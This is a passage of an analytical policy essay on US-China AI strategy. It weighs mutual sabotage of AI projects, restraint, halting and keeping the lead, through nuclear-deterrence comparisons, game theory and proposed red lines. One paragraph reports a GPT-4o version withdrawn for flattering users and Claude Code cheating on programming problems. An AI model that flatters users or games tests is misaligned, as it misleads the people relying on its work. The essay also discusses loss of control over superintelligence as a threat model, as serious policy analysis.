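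They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some useful AI, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. As of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a newer and less demanding proposal, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies would publish all their AI research, and dozens of them would catch up with the leaders and advance slowly together. Countries would also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". AI Futures Project shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, but it would slow frontier AI down and make it public, whereas Scher and colleagues would stop it.

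### Keeping the lead

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. This would have been a big change. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, a Washington think tank that Schmidt founded, says the Biden administration preferred pilot programs to moonshots. The most ambitious effort the memo identifies is a $2 billion program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced more than six years earlier.

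The commission's plan is a monopoly strategy, in which one country gets the most powerful AI before its rivals and tries to stay ahead. Its supporters can make a serious case that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it would be better for a democracy to do it. MAIM would freeze the present balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that MAIM would also give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

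Agreed limits might also suit the country that is behind. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argue that China knows it trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They add that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through their chips, factories and skilled people. They think a government that wants to be safe should build up all of these faster than its rivals.

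Wildeford and Delaney describe how a country might protect its lead. It would commit to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for rivals to judge its progress or know where to strike. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They call the strategy risky and do not endorse it, but they think it could still allow a decisive American victory and is not obviously more dangerous than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

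The hardening would work as deterrence by denial and the retaliation as deterrence by punishment. But secrecy would make an already frightened rival more afraid. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, asks American readers to imagine that Beijing has overtaken American labs and is about to reach AI that improves itself. Few Americans would expect a Chinese threat of retaliation to stop Washington from acting. Supporters of keeping the lead have to explain why Beijing would show more restraint in the same position.

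The lead also has to be large and secure, and in 2025 it was neither. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind and thought it could very likely steal an American model. Better security might prevent theft, but nothing in this strategy reduces the chance that the leader will lose control of its own system, and hurrying may increase that chance.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, offers a different argument for speed in her chapter of the 2025 volume. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would leave less time for such crises. Kreps also expects AGI itself to help.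 Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and if rivals ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

Her argument depends on openness, so it only partly supports a monopoly strategy. She assumes that states can follow one another's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and similar signs, and she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. A government that followed her advice could not also conceal its progress, as it would under the strategy Wildeford and Delaney describe. She concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would be a long period of ambiguity even in a race. The AI Futures Project's writers expect companies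 to build smarter-than-human AI in one to ten years.

Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies in a hurry already cut corners, he says. They used to hold back some new models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code found it cheating on programming problems. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

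These failures did little harm, but Brundage expects the same habits to be much more dangerous once armed forces depend on AI. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene, and an attack by a state that believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. He also fears that terrorists could use AI to carry out catastrophic attacks, and that people could lose control of AI systems. He wants countries to agree on safety and security standards, find ways to check compliance, and give one another reasons to take part.

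Kreps focuses on how long the dangerous period lasts, while Brundage focuses on how dangerous each year is. If a slow path takes ten years, with a 1 percent chance of war in each, the total risk is just under 10 percent. If racing halves the time but triples the yearly risk, the total rises to about 14 percent. If the yearly risk stays the same, racing cuts the total to about 5 percent. Neither estimates these numbers. But Kreps's argument depends on states and companies revealing more as they speed up, and the shorter testing times Brundage describes suggest that competition makes developers less careful. His evidence comes from companies, and states with military secrets to protect are unlikely to be more open.

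People's choice among these strategies may depend less on such evidence than on what they already believe about the value of reaching AGI first. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed the risk that China would reach AGI before an American company. Those who expected the winner to gain a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make relations between the two countries less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's progress.

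The table compares the four strategies on the main points in dispute. Its last column is based on the strategy Wildeford and Delaney describe and on the arguments of the National Institute for Public Policy, not on Kreps's more open version.

| Disputed point | MAIM | Resilience and restraint | Early halt | Keeping the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | A rival dominates or loses control | Panic about a sudden shift in power, and many smaller AI disasters | Superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it | A rival gets ahead |
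| Red line | Fully automated AI research | None clear enough to justify an attack | Large training runs and unmonitored chips | An attack on one's own AI projects |
| Observation | Spies can find the big projects | Useful for warning, too uncertain for starting wars | States can track chips better than research | Hide one's own progress |
| Sabotage and attack | Can disable a project | Cannot reliably stop a country's AI | Too late against advanced projects, useful against early ones | Hardening can make them fail |
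| Precedent and law | Self-defense, as against Iran's nuclear program | Formal pledges not to attack | Arms control and nonproliferation treaties | Training AI is legitimate, bombing data centers is not |
| Credibility | States will act if their survival is at stake | Threats of war on unclear evidence are hard to believe | Depends on leaders accepting the risk of extinction | Massive retaliation deters attackers |
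| Number of players | A few powers, with chips kept from rogue actors | Mainly two powers, plus terrorists and criminals | Every country, led by two | One leader |
| Verified limits | Threats provide leverage for inspections | Build confidence first | Agree on limits before dangerous systems exist | Limits help whoever is behind |

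## How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

Supporters and critics of MAIM both appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers stayed at peace because each remained vulnerable to the other, while Mazarr thinks it was because neither could disarm the other. Frelinger and Mueller draw a lesson about resilience similar to Mazarr's. Both accounts are accurate, because the Americans and the Soviets left their cities exposed but protected the weapons that threatened each other's cities. Much of the argument over the comparison is about whether a data center is more like the cities or the weapons.

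### What kept nuclear deterrence stable

Nuclear weapons changed war because their owner can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon takes this point from Schelling in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, and illustrates it with North Korea, which has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless it had a strong ally, but North Korea can now deter an invasion alone. This holds even though the United States has thousands more warheads, provided some of North Korea's would survive a first strike.

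Three conditions kept the superpowers' standoff stable. Each side could retaliate even after a nuclear first strike. There were false alarms, but the trigger for retaliation was clear because nobody disputed that a nuclear attack would call for a response. And retaliation was almost certain to do enormous damage.

Carrying out a nuclear threat might have been suicidal, so each side had reason to doubt that the other would do it. The scale of the threatened damage made up for that doubt because, as Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. A government that sees a 5 percent chance of its rival following through may be deterred if it stands to lose its cities, but probably not if it stands to lose a few data centers.

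In practice, neither superpower fully accepted this situation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, mutual assured destruction was only one of many competing strategies in the United States, and Mazarr accepts that both sides considered weapons suited to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja find this reassuring, because nuclear deterrence worked even though events strained its assumptions. MAIM may not have to meet every condition either. But threats of sabotage have a much narrower margin for error than nuclear threats did, because nuclear punishment was so terrible.

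### Seven features

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI deterrence lacks a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three. Some verdicts in the table differ from theirs, mainly because they sometimes consider AI-enabled attacks, whereas MAIM is a threat against AI projects.

| Feature | Nuclear attack and retaliation | AI projects and sabotage |
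|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear attack | Lacking, though states could agree on one |
| Visible trigger | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Present for large data centers, lacking for the work inside them |
| Attribution | Usually obvious | Present for the project's owner, often lacking for the saboteur |
| Ability to respond survives | Submarines can fire after an attack | Present until the project succeeds, perhaps not afterward |
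| Response succeeds | Almost certain | Unproven |
| Weapon stays under control | Warheads do nothing on their own | Doubtful, unless safety research can ensure it |
| Shared understanding | Took years to develop | Lacking, but states could acquire it |

A clear trigger for an attack is hard to find because AI research advances in steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. If each step is too small to justify an attack, a rival can reach superintelligence without giving anyone a reason to act.

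Outsiders also have to notice each step, which was easier with nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive debris on paper filters. Iskander Rehman writes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that some senior American officials doubted the test had happened until they saw more evidence. He expects no equivalent of the filters for superintelligence. He also cites the shock over cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that a rival's progress is hard to judge.

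Timing is another difficulty. A nuclear-armed government can wait and check before it responds, because its submarines can still fire after an attack. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, because a superintelligence might block any later attempt. A government may therefore have to decide on poor evidence, and it may lose the chance to carry out its threat while it waits for better evidence.

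How far a weapon can be controlled affects whether rival states can tolerate it. A warhead in storage threatens nobody until someone decides to use it. Even the doomsday device feared during the Cold War was, as Rehman notes, a rudimentary object without a will of its own. A superintelligence might do harm that its owner never ordered, so rivals have reason to object to its existence as well as its use.

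*Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't heard about it. But the superpowers also had to learn the logic of nuclear deterrence. At the 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, US defense secretary Robert McNamara argued to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defenses could cause an arms race and might even provoke a first strike against the country that built them. Kosygin rejected this argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting such defenses. Rivals could learn to understand MAIM in the same way, if AI progress leaves them enough time.

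### Deterring use and deterring acquisition

Under nuclear deterrence, each superpower let the other own thousands of warheads and threatened to retaliate only if attacked. Under MAIM, states would stop a rival from even acquiring superintelligence. Mazarr says this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM would make the threat of striking first a permanent part of the system.

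Under MAIM, a government that wants to preserve the balance may have to make the first hostile move, because a rival's research continues unless someone intervenes. Under nuclear deterrence, the superpowers could keep the peace by doing nothing, since war would begin only if one of them attacked.

MAIM also requires its target to give up more than nuclear deterrence did. A superpower that refrained from using its bombs kept them and the security they brought, while a state that refrains from building superintelligence gives up whatever wealth, medicine and military power it hoped to gain. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that nuclear war was irrational for both sides, whereas a government that expects the winner of the AGI race to take everything may think losing is worse than fighting.

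Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also expects development to be harder to deter than use. A government can't easily make a clear threat against a capability it can't yet describe, or tell when a rival is about to reach it. Lonergan compares AI with cyberweapons. Great powers have struggled to stop one another from developing and using cyberweapons in general, but have done better at deterring particular attacks.

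As part of their evidence, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. This is a good reason to think that vague threats can deter the use of a weapon. But those threats did not stop rivals from building cyberweapons, and MAIM has to prevent development.

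Lonergan does see one possibility for deterring development. A state might influence a rival's plans by credibly threatening what AI projects need, such as electricity, data centers and advanced chips.

### Counterproliferation as the closer match

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics take the nuclear comparison too literally. They call it "pedagogical", a way of explaining MAIM, and base their case on the features of AI itself. They think counterproliferation, the effort to keep others from getting nuclear weapons, is a closer match, and they give Iran as an example. They also think MAIM has less to achieve than nuclear deterrence, which has had to prevent nuclear war for generations. MAIM would only have to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement.

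Wildeford and Delaney partly anticipate this reply, observing in a footnote that for countries outside the five officially recognized nuclear powers, building a bomb is itself the red line. Nuclear-armed states have always tolerated each other's weapons while trying to keep other countries from getting them. Acting to prevent acquisition is therefore less of a break with the past than Mazarr suggests.

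But if counterproliferation is the right comparison, supporters of MAIM can no longer cite the Cold War's long peace as evidence that it would work. That peace suggests that nuclear-armed rivals can deter each other from attacking, but it is poor evidence that they can stop each other's research. MAIM would have governments stop research in countries that have nuclear weapons. The best-known attacks on nuclear programs, such as those on Iraq's Osirak reactor and Iran's facilities, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States already had the bomb when the Soviet Union, and later China, were building theirs, and it chose to let both of them finish even though neither had a bomb yet.

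Some lessons of the Cold War still apply, including the importance of a second-strike capability, which a nuclear-armed state would keep even if its AI project were sabotaged. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. A government that has lost its main AI project and fears domination may care a great deal, so nuclear deterrence limits how forcefully anyone can safely enforce MAIM.

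Leaders' beliefs also matter as much as they did in the Cold War. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military value to a nervous rival, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it. Following his advice would make MAIM harder to establish, because a government won't risk war to stop a project it considers unimportant.

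### The ABM Treaty and a pact against hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues use a Cold War agreement to support their proposal that states leave data centers unfortified. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that if one side builds interceptors, the other has an incentive to build more missiles to overwhelm them. A state with good enough defenses might also be tempted to strike first, hoping to intercept whatever missiles the enemy had left.

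The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole countries against ballistic missiles. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site apiece, and the United States kept its silo defenses while the Soviet Union kept those around Moscow. Each side monitored the other with satellites and similar means, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it. A joint commission dealt with suspicions of violations, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

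The negotiators also had to deal with dual-use equipment, because a powerful radar built for air traffic control could help guide interceptors. As the Department of State (1972) told President Nixon, the two sides banned most large modern radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square meters, exceeded three million. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior.

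A pact against hardening data centers would have the same purpose as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but states would find it harder to accept. Mueller thinks nuclear vulnerability owed far more to the physics of missile defense than to American enthusiasm for being vulnerable. Under the treaty, both sides agreed to give up a defense that probably would not have worked well. Companies can protect data centers at least in part, so a pact against hardening them would mean giving up a useful defense. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is so large, and duplicates so much of its equipment, that making it vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be difficult. Private companies own most of the industry, which makes the politics difficult too.

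Vulnerability would also do more harm in peacetime than it did under nuclear deterrence. Soviet missiles could reach Chicago throughout the 1970s, but the Soviet Union could exploit this only by starting a nuclear war. Anyone who finds a flaw in a data center's software can exploit it at any time, cheaply and perhaps in secret. Mueller notes that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack that costs almost nothing.

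Inspectors could verify some forms of restraint more easily than others. Satellites could probably spot a large data center being built underground or air-defense missiles appearing next to one, but they could not detect better passwords, background checks on staff or a spare copy of the model weights in another city. A practical pact might therefore limit only visible, military-style protection. It could set a threshold like the one for radars, such as a ban on underground data centers above a certain electrical capacity. But companies could then keep improving their cybersecurity until missile strikes were the main threat left.

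The treaty also distinguished between protecting weapons and protecting people. It let the United States defend some missile silos, since surviving missiles can be used to retaliate, but it kept most cities exposed. A data center doesn't fit neatly into either category. If superintelligence could disarm a rival, a fortified data center would be as alarming as a nationwide missile shield, and Hendrycks and colleagues would be right to want it exposed. If AI mainly makes a country richer and its armed forces somewhat better, fortifying a data center removes a tempting target without threatening anyone's survival, and Mazarr would be right to recommend it.

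The ABM Treaty lasted almost thirty years, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with helping make later nuclear cuts possible. In 2001 President George W. Bush called for security based on more than the "grim premise" of mutual destruction, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI, a nuclear security organization. Fearon thinks the withdrawal helped push Russia toward weapons that missile defenses can't stop, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* warns that Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, could put Russian and Chinese second strikes at risk, at least for a time.

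Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff they describe to be temporary, so a pact on data centers would not need to last thirty years. It would need a different withdrawal clause, however. Six months' notice was reasonable for missile defenses, which take years to build, but would be far too long during an intelligence recursion.

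## Whether a rival's superintelligence would be feared enough to attack

A government will attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project only if it thinks letting the project continue would be worse than attacking. Supporters of MAIM think governments could reach that conclusion if they feared that the rival would dominate them or lose control of its system.

### The fear of domination

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into separate claims. The claim underlying the others is that China would expect to become almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would no longer be a great power. Delaney thinks this claim is about 70 percent likely.

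The reasoning is that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. The leading country could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects to keep them from catching up, while it built up its economy and eventually its armed forces. Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time if this took months or years. If it happened much faster, China might find out too late to act, and if it happened much more slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead.

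Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven. He thinks developers will probably need new training methods and more varied hardware, which would make progress even more uneven. Uneven progress makes total dominance less likely, but it can still be frightening. A country far ahead in finding submarines or breaking into military networks could threaten a rival's survival even if it were no better at biology.

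A rival might also keep up by stealing models. If Chinese spies could still steal model weights after the United States had automated its AI research, the American lead might never become large, and Delaney thinks China might rely on theft instead of attacking. But a stolen model needs chips to run on. If American developers can run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and China has a fifth as many chips, China can run only 2,000, so it would start to fall behind again even with identical software.

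Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defense possible. A disarming strike would be extremely complicated and would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse it against the enemy's real forces. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off the internet and find other ways to deliver warheads. Delaney considers more speculative methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive even those. An attack that disabled 95 percent of 600 warheads would leave 30.

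Fearon's argument against fearing conquest seems convincing, at least for the early years of superintelligence. It is less reassuring about decline, because a country can keep all its missiles and still lose its markets and allies. But governments have usually tolerated relative decline when the alternative was nuclear war.

Leaders may act on a belief that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage even if it can't. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, identify three things that America's adversaries might doubt: whether AI can provide such an advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. Suppose a Chinese leader gives the first a 50 percent chance, and each of the others a 50 percent chance if the one before it holds. The leader would then put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. If the leader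 thinks nuclear war would be as bad as subjugation, an attack that carries more than a 12.5 percent risk of nuclear war makes no sense, even if it is certain to stop the project.

Patell and Guest want the United States to reduce these fears by committing itself to restraint, but they see two difficulties. A government usually makes a promise believable by accepting a penalty if it breaks its word, and penalties that matter today might be trivial to a country with overwhelming power. The country's leaders may also change, or become more ambitious as domination gets easier. Delaney mentions a possible technical commitment, in which American developers would design AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would want to constrain itself that much. A partial commitment could still help, because an adversary that puts the danger at 12.5 percent may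 need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

How much China has to fear depends partly on how far behind it is. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives American companies a narrow lead in the most advanced models, though Chinese companies are arguably ahead in using AI in industry. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that a founder of the American AI company Anthropic expected Chinese developers to match its Mythos model within six to twelve months. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

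A gap of six months to a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, at least as large as the six months Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025. The estimate is rough because some of the best American systems are not public. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how US authorities use export controls to keep some models from the public and limit others to approved users.

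A new American rule may widen the gap. Chinese developers had avoided importing Nvidia chips by using them in overseas data centers. Since November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, companies have needed licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If all the leading Chinese developers slowed to half their previous speed and American developers did not slow, the gap would grow by six months every year. That is probably close to the worst case for China, since developers may find other chips or more efficient methods, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate its effects.

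If the rule works, China will be less able to race but will have more to fear. By making copying less useful, the rule would also weaken China's hope of catching up, which is one of its reasons not to attack. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce in a contest for a powerful military technology makes more sense the closer the contest is. China Books Review draws a similar lesson from nuclear history, predicting that serious talks about controlling AI will have to wait until Beijing has comparable systems. A wide gap, which supporters of keeping the lead see as protection, would also give China its best reason for sabotage.

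### The fear of losing control

A government that trusts the owner of an AI project may still want to stop the project, because a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the owner's allies too. Promises to use the system peacefully don't reduce this danger, because the owner couldn't keep them after losing control of it.

Unlike fear of domination, fear of losing control can also make restraint mutual. A government that fears only domination wants to stop its rival's project and finish its own, but one that thinks nobody can control superintelligence has a reason to stop both. It might even welcome a warning from its rival, since both would want to avoid the same accident.

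For deterrence to work, governments have to doubt their own developers. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments each see the other as the problem. If each thinks only the other is careless, both may conclude that they should build superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate how a race can make a government less cautious. Some of the project's physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think states racing to superintelligence might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

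Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, whereas any figure for superintelligence is a judgment. Still, the contrast between the two figures shows how fear of domination can outweigh fear of losing control. This is also a problem for MAIM, because a government that accepts a 10 percent risk in its own project will struggle to persuade anyone that the same risk justifies attacking somebody else's.

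### Whether restraint is rational for both

Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November 2026, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They added in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier systems.

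The usual objection is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view, which it rejects, with numerical scores. Each state scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and score 2, although both would score 3 if they held back.

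These numbers only rank the outcomes, and they leave out the chance of a disaster that ruins both states. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 10 percent if one state races, 15 percent if both do, and zero if neither does, and that a disaster gives each state a score of −10. The average scores are then as follows.

| What a state does | Its score if the rival holds back | Its score if the rival races |
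|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | −1 |
| Races | 2.6 | 0.2 |

A state is now better off holding back if its rival does, but still better off racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also argues, without calculating a threshold, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore depends heavily on their claim about verification.

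The conclusion also depends on how much leaders fear losing control, which makes restraint easier to justify, and how much they fear domination by a rival, which makes it much harder. If a state that races alone runs only a 5 percent risk of disaster, it scores 3.3, compared with 3 for restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. If leaders think domination by a rival is as bad as the disaster itself, they need to be about 96 percent sure that the rival will hold back before restraint is justified.

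*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible result with a more general model. Countries tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of going faster. When the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may accelerate anyway. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, but real governments may not. If only one government takes loss of control seriously, the other will keep racing, and the worried government must decide how to respond.

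A Lowy Institute article on deterrence is gloomier, arguing that it is rational to ignore the danger because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. In the example above, this is true for a state whose rival is already racing, since joining the race raises the danger only from 10 to 15 percent. If joining raised it above 25 percent, the state would do better to stay out. Whether to race therefore depends largely on how much danger a second project adds, which nobody knows.

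A choice between racing and holding back also leaves out attack, the response that MAIM relies on. In the table, a state facing a determined rival gets 0.2 by joining the race, so it will attack only if it expects more than that from attacking. A state too weak to race gets −1, so it may be more tempted to attack. Delaney thinks this describes Russia better than China.

### What governments have shown

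American rhetoric gives other countries some grounds for fearing domination. MacCarthy quotes the American goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief among US policymakers that whoever reaches something like AGI first will win. Policymakers who believe this presumably fear a Chinese victory too. But the article connects this belief with export controls, which are much less aggressive than sabotage.

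The evidence that China fears domination is thinner. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not think a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese planners still think this way, they won't be reassured that a private company owns the most advanced system.

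Both governments have shown more open concern about AI disasters. ChinaFile suggests that the release of Mythos alarmed American officials enough to open talks with China, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that China's account of their November meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese commentator Zhang Yue argued in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) that growing rivalry makes cooperation on shared risks more important.

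This concern has not yet led either country to give up much. Gewirtz and Sheehan judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither was ready to slow down. The alarm over Mythos was also mainly about what people could do with a powerful hacking tool, rather than about losing control of a superintelligence.

None of these statements treats a rival's AI project as a reason for war. Intelligence assessments and military plans would be the most useful evidence, but governments keep them secret. Public statements are a poor substitute because Chinese leaders who were very afraid of American superintelligence might keep quiet to avoid looking weak, and leaders who weren't worried could still talk about the danger to try to slow the Americans down.

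## Which AI projects would trigger a response

A government willing to attack a rival's AI project must decide what would trigger an attack. If it acts on an early sign, it may attack ordinary commercial research, but if it waits for a late one, it may run out of time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the time available "breakout time", meaning how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Threats can deter a rival only if other states can detect a breakout and stop it within that time.

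Suppose a government needs two weeks to notice a change in a rival's project, a month to confirm it and decide what to do, and two weeks to carry out an attack. If an intelligence recursion made progress ten times faster, the rival would make as much progress in those two months as it would in twenty months at the present pace.

### Five places to draw the line

| Red line | Distance from the danger | Can a state cross it in small steps? | Harmless AI it would cover |
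|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Very short | Yes, as people do less and less of the research | Little, apart from automated safety research |
| Named dangerous capabilities | Short | Yes, as each model improves on the last | Models whose skills also help defenders and doctors |
| Size of a training run | Moderate, and shrinking as methods improve | Not in one run, but smaller runs can improve an existing model | Most large commercial models |
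| Chips in one place | Long | Yes, by adding chips or using several sites | Nearly all large AI services |
| Chip manufacture | Longest | With difficulty, since factories take years to build | All advanced AI, and other electronics |

Hendrycks prefers the recursion line. In a post that MIRI's David Abecassis quotes, he describes the trigger as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and expects a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. A government could threaten such projects without threatening chatbots. But Abecassis thinks this is the latest point at which anyone could react, because permitted work, such as autonomous software development, would already be close to producing a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.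 With the two-month response in the example above, rivals could stop a recursion that took a year but not one that took six weeks.

Drawing the line at specific capabilities comes closer to what people fear. In a 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues list highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But developers may already have crossed parts of this line. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues note that some leading systems without safeguards beat experts on numerous virology tests. Armed forces also want several of these capabilities, so a state that complied under threat would be giving up a weapon it wants.

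The size of a training run is a number, so its meaning is not open to dispute. MIRI's proposed halt uses such numbers. However, developers can often improve an existing model with far less computation than they needed to train it. Barnett and Scher think rivals could sabotage large runs relatively easily, but might get no early warning if developers needed only a small amount of further training. They also warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a state with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, and would find it hard to prove that they had done so.

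Abecassis prefers limits on large concentrations of chips or on the factories that make them, which avoid a problem with limits on how companies use chips. A state that forbids one use of a rival's chips should expect the owner to find another within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) inadvertently gives an example. In August, the company saw early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, but a rise in other models' share offset about 85 percent of the fall.

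Drawing the line at chip manufacture would give the most warning, but it would not cover chips that companies already own, which Barnett and Scher think may be enough for some dangerous work. They raise the possibility of dismantling data centers, chips or factories, and compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their own warships. Chip factories also have many customers outside frontier AI. Much of the advanced production is in Taiwan, so a threat aimed at American AI companies could affect Taiwan first.

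### No clear moment to act

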